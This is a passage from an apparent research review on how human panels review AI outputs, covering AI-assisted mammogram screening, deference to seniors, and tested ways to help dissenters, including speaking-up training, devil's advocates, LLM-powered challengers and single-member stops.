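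Four of the 11 extra cancers in Aberdeen had already gone to arbitration in routine screening, which happened there when the first two readers disagreed. In each case, therefore, one reader had wanted to recall the woman and a third had decided against it. The AI's flag led to another review, in which the senior readers agreed with the overruled reader. The flag thus helped a correct dissenter without the dissenter having to do anything. It may have persuaded the senior readers, or they may have benefited from a second look and from their instructions to recall women even for subtle changes.

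The Aberdeen panels spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases and recalled fewer than 1% of those women, compared with 5 of the 16 women whose cases took more than two minutes. De Vries and colleagues take this speed as a sign that senior readers were willing to override the AI. In more than half of the dismissed cases, the panels' reason was that nothing had changed since the last mammogram, which a reader can check quickly. Judging whether the quick dismissals were correct requires years of follow-up to see whether the women had cancer.

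GEMINI's headline result, 10.4% more cancers found with up to 31% less reading, combines these live reviews with a simulation. In the simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that no recall was needed. A simulation cannot show whether first readers would become less careful once they knew no colleague would check their work.

The German study also shows why a panel should consider radiologists' findings as well as the AI's. The AI failed to flag 13 cancers that a radiologist did flag, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. All nine of the invasive cancers that only the AI flagged had features of slow-growing disease, and some might never have harmed the women. Any one reader could send a case to the meeting, so a radiologist could refer a suspicious case even if the AI had not flagged it.

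### Missing evidence on rank and discussion

These studies report only one joint decision for each woman, not who on the panel outranked whom, who spoke, or who changed their mind. If a panel dismissed an AI flag, both radiologists may have seen nothing, or the junior one may have seen a faint shadow and let it go when the senior one dismissed it.

Some of the data needed to analyse the effect of rank exist. Warren and colleagues recorded which pair judged each batch, and their readers had between 3 and 36 years of experience, so it should be possible to compare pairs with similar experience to pairs with unequal experience. That comparison still would not show whose opinion prevailed. The programme director at the German meetings presumably had some authority over the readers, but the published results do not separate the director's view from theirs. Aberdeen used only senior readers for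 its extra reviews, which may have reduced the effect of rank but also made it impossible to measure.

The best evidence on relative standing comes from the same Aberdeen service before it used AI. De Vries and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 screening examinations by 11 readers, who formed 81 pairs. The second reader could look up the first reader's opinion and identity. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves than with less experienced ones. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's extra years of experience was −0.40, so the difference in experience accounts for about 16% of the variation in agreement between pairs.

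This could be deference or sensible reliance on someone who has read far more mammograms. The records do not show whether second readers actually looked, and years of experience are only a rough guide to rank. Pairs that agreed more did not find fewer cancers, but the study left out cancers that appeared between screenings, which pairs that agree too much would be most likely to miss.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a much larger English study of 1.1 million women at 43 centres, found that when the first reader recalled a woman, second readers were more likely to recall her too if they could see that decision. This influence can keep a case from reaching arbitration, because the two readers appear to agree.

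## Trials of ways to help dissenters intervene

A dissenter on most review panels has to interrupt colleagues and change their minds, whereas a breast-screening reader's recorded suspicion can send a case to arbitration. Researchers have tested several ways to help dissenters intervene, but many of the tests measured only whether people spoke. A method can get more people to speak without changing the panel's decisions, or it can lead the panel to override more correct AI outputs along with the wrong ones.

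### Speaking-up training

Courses on speaking up teach people how to word an objection and let them practise it. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions who were attending a compulsory crisis-management course. Thirty-five took the workshop before a simulated operation, and the other 36, the control group, took it afterwards. The simulation included three events that called for speaking up, and the researchers wanted to compare problems that came from a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist.

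The trained group did not speak up significantly more in any of the three. The researchers concluded that teaching alone was ineffective, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If half of the untrained anaesthetists spoke up, a comparison of this size would probably detect a rise to 80% but miss one to 70%.

In the debriefings, anaesthetists most often said they held back because they were unsure about the problem, stereotyped others on the team, knew the person they would have challenged, respected that person's experience or expected repercussions. A workshop can do little about most of these. The five things they most often said had helped them speak up included a formula for doing so, which a workshop can teach, and a second opinion, which it can't provide. Familiarity was among the most common reasons given both for speaking up and for holding back, so a panel whose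 members have worked together for years may find dissent easier or harder than a panel of strangers.

Other tests of training had better results. A review of 11 studies, summarised on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, found that assertiveness training significantly improved nurses' speaking-up behaviour but not their attitudes or confidence. To work, the courses needed enough time, structured content and several teaching methods. *Speaking up for patient safety* (Weiss, 2014), a doctoral thesis based on simulations, found that a course taken by nurses and resident doctors together helped the nurses but not the residents.

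Training may therefore do more for nurses than for doctors, perhaps because nurses start with less practice at contradicting doctors. But profession can't be the whole explanation, since training did strengthen anaesthesia residents' challenges in an earlier trial. The length of the training could also matter, as 50 minutes is short. All these results concern what people said, and they don't show whether colleagues heeded the objections or whether trained staff also objected more often to correct orders.

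### What leaders say

Changing a few sentences that a senior says is easier than changing a junior's habits. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, a randomised trial published in 2014, 55 medical students learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged 28 randomly chosen students with lines such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the other 27 with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told every student to cut without burning first.

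In the encouraged group, 23 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with eight (30%) in the discouraged group. This measure is stricter than speaking up alone because it excludes students who asked a question and then cut anyway.

The trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so the gap could come mostly from encouragement or mostly from discouragement. The researchers concluded that a discouraging environment reduces speaking up. If that is the main effect, a hospital would gain much more by stopping its rudest consultants from silencing people than by having civil consultants add a friendly phrase.

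The instruction was always wrong, as in the other clinical simulations, so the trial couldn't show whether encouragement would also produce more mistaken objections. If the juniors in the three-reviewer example voiced 82% of their doubts instead of 30%, the panel would catch about 27 more errors in every 1,000 outputs from an AI that is right 80% of the time. The panel would also reject about 37 more correct answers, unless it treated objections as reasons to check the evidence.

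The language that best encourages people to speak up may depend on their profession. Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues (2018), in *We can do it! Inclusive leader language promotes voice behavior*, recorded 126 nurses, residents and attending physicians in 26 teams as they managed medical emergencies. The researchers counted how often leaders said "we" and how often they explicitly invited or appreciated contributions. Leaders' use of "we" was more strongly related to speaking up among residents, who shared the leader's profession, while explicit invitations were more strongly related to speaking up among nurses. Weiss's thesis had similarly reported that "we" helped nurses only when they felt that nurses and physicians had close relations.

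A nurse may not be sure that a doctor's "we" includes nurses, but "What have you noticed?" is clearly addressed to the nurse. However, the researchers did not assign leaders their words, so leaders may have invited more comments from nurses who were already speaking, or had more time for invitations when a case was going well. The study also measured contributions in general, while a review panel needs remarks that contradict its leader.

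### Why role-played dissent may do less

Another remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the view the group favours, whatever they privately believe. The role should protect the speaker, since everyone knows that objecting is part of the job, and it gives the group at least one objection to answer.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that varied whether an objection seemed sincere while keeping its arguments the same. Each participant judged how much compensation someone should get, and read messages that seemed to come from other group members but that the researchers had written in advance. Two members agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some versions, another member, person B, argued for a high amount, and participants were told either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter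 had asked B to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, which the researchers sorted into the participants' own ideas and paraphrases of what they had read.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in the first comparison of this kind, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to strengthen the opinion they already had. The researchers then tested whether knowing the advocate's real view would help. They compared an advocate who privately held the assigned view, one who held the opposite view and one whose view nobody knew, and measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. On these measures, a real dissenter was more effective than all three, including the advocate who believed the assigned view.

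Nemeth explained the difference in an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She said that someone who truly holds a different view stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. On the ward, the consultant could thank an appointed advocate and move on. A junior who really thinks the patient will bleed would be harder to ignore, though the clinical simulations suggest that a consultant can still do so.

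Nemeth measured the quality of ideas, not whether a group made the right decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, caution that reading an opposing opinion may have a different effect from arguing with the person who holds it. They therefore tested real disagreement by giving 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which members had to pool their separate facts to identify the best of four job candidates.

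Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed found the right one significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. Their discussions were more intensive and, to a lesser extent, less biased towards facts that everyone already knew or that supported the speaker's preference. Having a member who favoured the right candidate raised the success rate further. One dissenter in a group of three helped as much as three different preferences.

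On the ward, such a disagreement could keep the discussion going long enough for someone to mention the blood result. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in an earlier hidden-profile experiment, but their method had only partly produced the intended split of opinions.

A devil's advocate can still help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found assigned dissent improves group decisions compared with no dissent, which matters when a panel unanimously accepts a wrong output and so has no real dissenter. Assigned and real dissent may also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups that repeatedly allocated money between two options. Groups became less inclined to persist with a losing option when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's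 advocate. Perhaps the role gave a real dissenter an excuse to keep talking.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared using a devil's advocate, someone assigned to dissent, with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

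### A language model that argues with the AI

A machine has no standing to lose by playing devil's advocate. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach as a remedy for groups' over-reliance on a recidivism algorithm, which the same researchers had found earlier. They collected data from 120 online groups that started with three members each, though some lost one. For every defendant, members privately predicted whether the person would reoffend, saw an AI system's prediction, discussed the case and then gave final answers, with the majority answer becoming the group's decision.

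The AI system was new, and the researchers had deliberately trained it on biased data. It had been right in six of the eight practice cases, but it was right in only about 56% of the real cases, and in 37.5% of those involving Black defendants with few prior offences, a group left out of its training data. Participants therefore had some reason to trust it more than its accuracy justified.

In 24 groups, people talked only among themselves. The other groups also had a devil's advocate that ran on the language model GPT-3.5. Its four versions challenged either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and either posted three short critiques at the start or took part throughout. The versions that took part throughout checked whether each message analysed the case and, if the writer took the side the advocate was meant to oppose, questioned the reasoning.

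Groups with an interactive advocate arguing against the AI made significantly more accurate decisions than groups without an advocate, by 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly seven percentage points at most. The evidence is weak because the *p*-value was 0.047 and the study compared four versions of the advocate on several outcomes. The gain came mainly from the kinds of cases the AI had been trained on. None of the four advocates significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, which was the error they were meant to prevent.

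Challenging the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model's arguments were not convincing enough to persuade a majority, or that the challenge lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. The design could also explain the result. Both kinds of advocate argue against the AI's answer when most members agree with it, but an advocate against the majority has to defend that answer when most members disagree. If a review panel were about to override a wrong output, this advocate would argue for keeping it.

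An objection from an advocate that always opposes the AI gives no information about whether the output is wrong, because the advocate would have objected anyway. It can help only by making people look again. In this experiment, groups with an advocate did look for longer, writing about 200 more words than groups without one. They also enjoyed the experience less and found their teammates' information less useful. They rated their own performance lowest of all the groups, although they were the most accurate. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own," and some stopped listening when advocates repeated themselves.

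This experiment measured whether decisions were correct, which most tests of speaking up do not. But its participants were anonymous and equal in rank, so the results don't show whether the advocate would make a junior more willing to contradict a consultant. Newer language models would also argue far better than GPT-3.5 did, which could make an advocate more useful when the AI output is wrong and more harmful when it is right.

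### Passing on a junior's view as the AI's own

If a junior fears the consequences of objecting, someone else could make the objection. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system do this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They recruited 96 people in Korea and formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. Both seniors and juniors believed that the seniors could award the junior a bonus, although everyone was paid the same in the end. Each group decided by text chat whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Instructions steered seniors towards a cautious option and juniors towards a bold one.

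Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In the decision with AI, GPT-4o posted a polite counterargument to the majority's opinion every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel. Mixing the junior's views with the AI's was meant to hide even the fact that someone in the group disagreed.

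| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also passed on junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Counterarguments alone made juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalised. One said that because the AI disagreed, they no longer felt like the only one who stood out. The hidden channel made juniors feel less satisfied and more marginalised. They sent no more messages than before, and the increase in typing was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although Lee and colleagues describe the channel as raising participation. The drop in psychological safety was much clearer than the increase in typing.

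The seniors' behaviour explains much of this. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior who had expected the AI's backing to give an idea more weight felt intimidated when the seniors passed over it. The junior had avoided blame for the objection but had also lost the chance to defend it. Juniors also complained that they had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. One wondered who would be responsible if the AI's version of an argument changed the decision.

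Neither version of the AI seems to have changed what groups decided. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time across all conditions. But each version was present for only 12 decisions, so the experiment could have detected only a very large change. The decisions also had no right answer, so a group that followed its junior wouldn't necessarily have chosen better.

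None of the groups in the experiment was reviewing an AI output. On a panel that was, seniors would hear one machine's objection to another's output, and might take the objection more seriously or ignore both machines. The experiment also doesn't count against anonymity in general, because it didn't test messages that seniors knew came from a colleague without knowing which one. That kind of anonymity would be hard to arrange in a group with a single junior. Evidence might be easier to pass on anonymously than opinions. A message such as "This morning's kidney result is outside the normal range" doesn't need a named author, because the consultant can check the result.

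### Recording judgements before seeing the AI output

Procedures can also spare dissenters from having to choose when to object. The simplest is for each reviewer to write down a judgement before seeing the AI output or hearing a senior member's view. The panel can then see who disagreed at the start, and which approvals were independent and which were copied.

The herding models predict a benefit from having people judge privately first, but several studies that used this step did not test its effect. Every group in the devil's advocate experiment recorded private predictions first, with or without an advocate. So did every student in the Milan puzzle experiment, and in London every pair of arbitrators looked at the mammogram before seeing anyone's opinion. To measure what the step adds, researchers would have to leave it out for some panels.

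It takes time, because reviewers have to work through each case without help, and saving that work is often the reason for buying the AI system. Written commitments may also make people stubborn, as settling on a group answer first may have done in Milan.

The form should ask reviewers for the facts behind their verdicts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe how groups whose members hold different information often go wrong by bargaining over initial preferences without discussing the facts behind them. A sheet that shows only two approvals and one objection makes this more likely. If the newest doctor writes "kidney function falling since yesterday" next to the objection, the panel can check it.

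### Asking juniors to speak first

When a panel can't collect written judgements, its most junior member could speak first and its most senior member last. This takes almost no extra time. The argument for this order is inferred from the herding models. A small example shows that speaking order is only part of what matters.

Suppose a panel must choose between two equally likely answers. The consultant is right 80% of the time and each of two juniors is right 75% of the time, all independently. If the consultant speaks first, both juniors should follow, and the panel is right 80% of the time. If the juniors speak first and each reports a private view, the consultant should follow them when they agree and decide alone when they don't, which makes the panel right 86% of the time.

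But if the second junior takes the first one's opinion into account, and tosses a coin when it conflicts with their own, the panel is right only 81% of the time. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second junior giving the opinion they would have formed alone, so the chair would have to ask for that explicitly.

Speaking first spares the junior from knowingly contradicting the consultant, but it also means the junior can't hide a mistake by agreeing with somebody. A consultant who ridicules a wrong answer will teach the junior to give vague ones. The rule also loses much of its value if the AI's output is already on the screen.

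### Letting one member order a stop

A single-member stop lets a dissenter halt an output without persuading anyone first, but reviewers will also stop some correct outputs. To roughly estimate how many, we can return to the earlier example and assume that each of three reviewers independently notices a wrong output with probability 0.6 and mistakenly doubts a correct one with probability 0.1, and that every doubt leads to a stop.

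| AI is right | Wrong outputs stopped, per 1,000 reviewed | Right outputs stopped | Share of stops that concern an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 187 of 200 | 217 of 800 | 46% |
| 98% of the time | 19 of 20 | 266 of 980 | 7% |

With the more accurate system, 14 of every 15 stops are false alarms. If each stop takes five minutes to resolve, the panel spends about 24 hours on stops per 1,000 outputs to re-examine 19 errors. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for appointment letters.

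Whether the stops improve decisions depends on how accurate the second look is. If it corrects 80% of the errors that reach it, the panel gains about 15 right decisions, but that gain disappears if the second look also wrongly overturns more than about one in 18 of the right outputs that somebody stopped. A second look can also dismiss correct flags, as London's arbitrators did with flags raised by AI.

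People with the power to stop a mistake may not use it. Each student in the surgical trial could prevent the mistake by not cutting, yet only 8 of the 27 whom the surgeon had discouraged both questioned the order and refused. Most of the nurses in Hofling's experiment took the drug from the cupboard, though leaving it there would have prevented an overdose. A formal right to stop might have emboldened some of them, but neither study tested one.

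Some hospitals have tried a related measure, a set route for raising a concern with someone more senior when the first person doesn't respond. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes one for nursing teams. Its designers thought communication training was insufficient, so they wanted to simplify the process. They judged the pathway a simple and effective way to escalate concerns in real time, but their evidence was a voluntary survey of staff's awareness and opinions of it, which can't show whether it changed any decisions. They also warn that some front-line staff may still hesitate, even in hospitals that take a strong stand against retaliation.

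Whether a stop is safe depends on what happens to the patient in the meantime. Holding back a blood thinner for ten minutes while three doctors read a blood result will seldom do harm, but holding back sepsis treatment while a nurse looks for a doctor could. A panel would therefore need to decide beforehand which treatments go ahead during a stop, who has to respond and how quickly.
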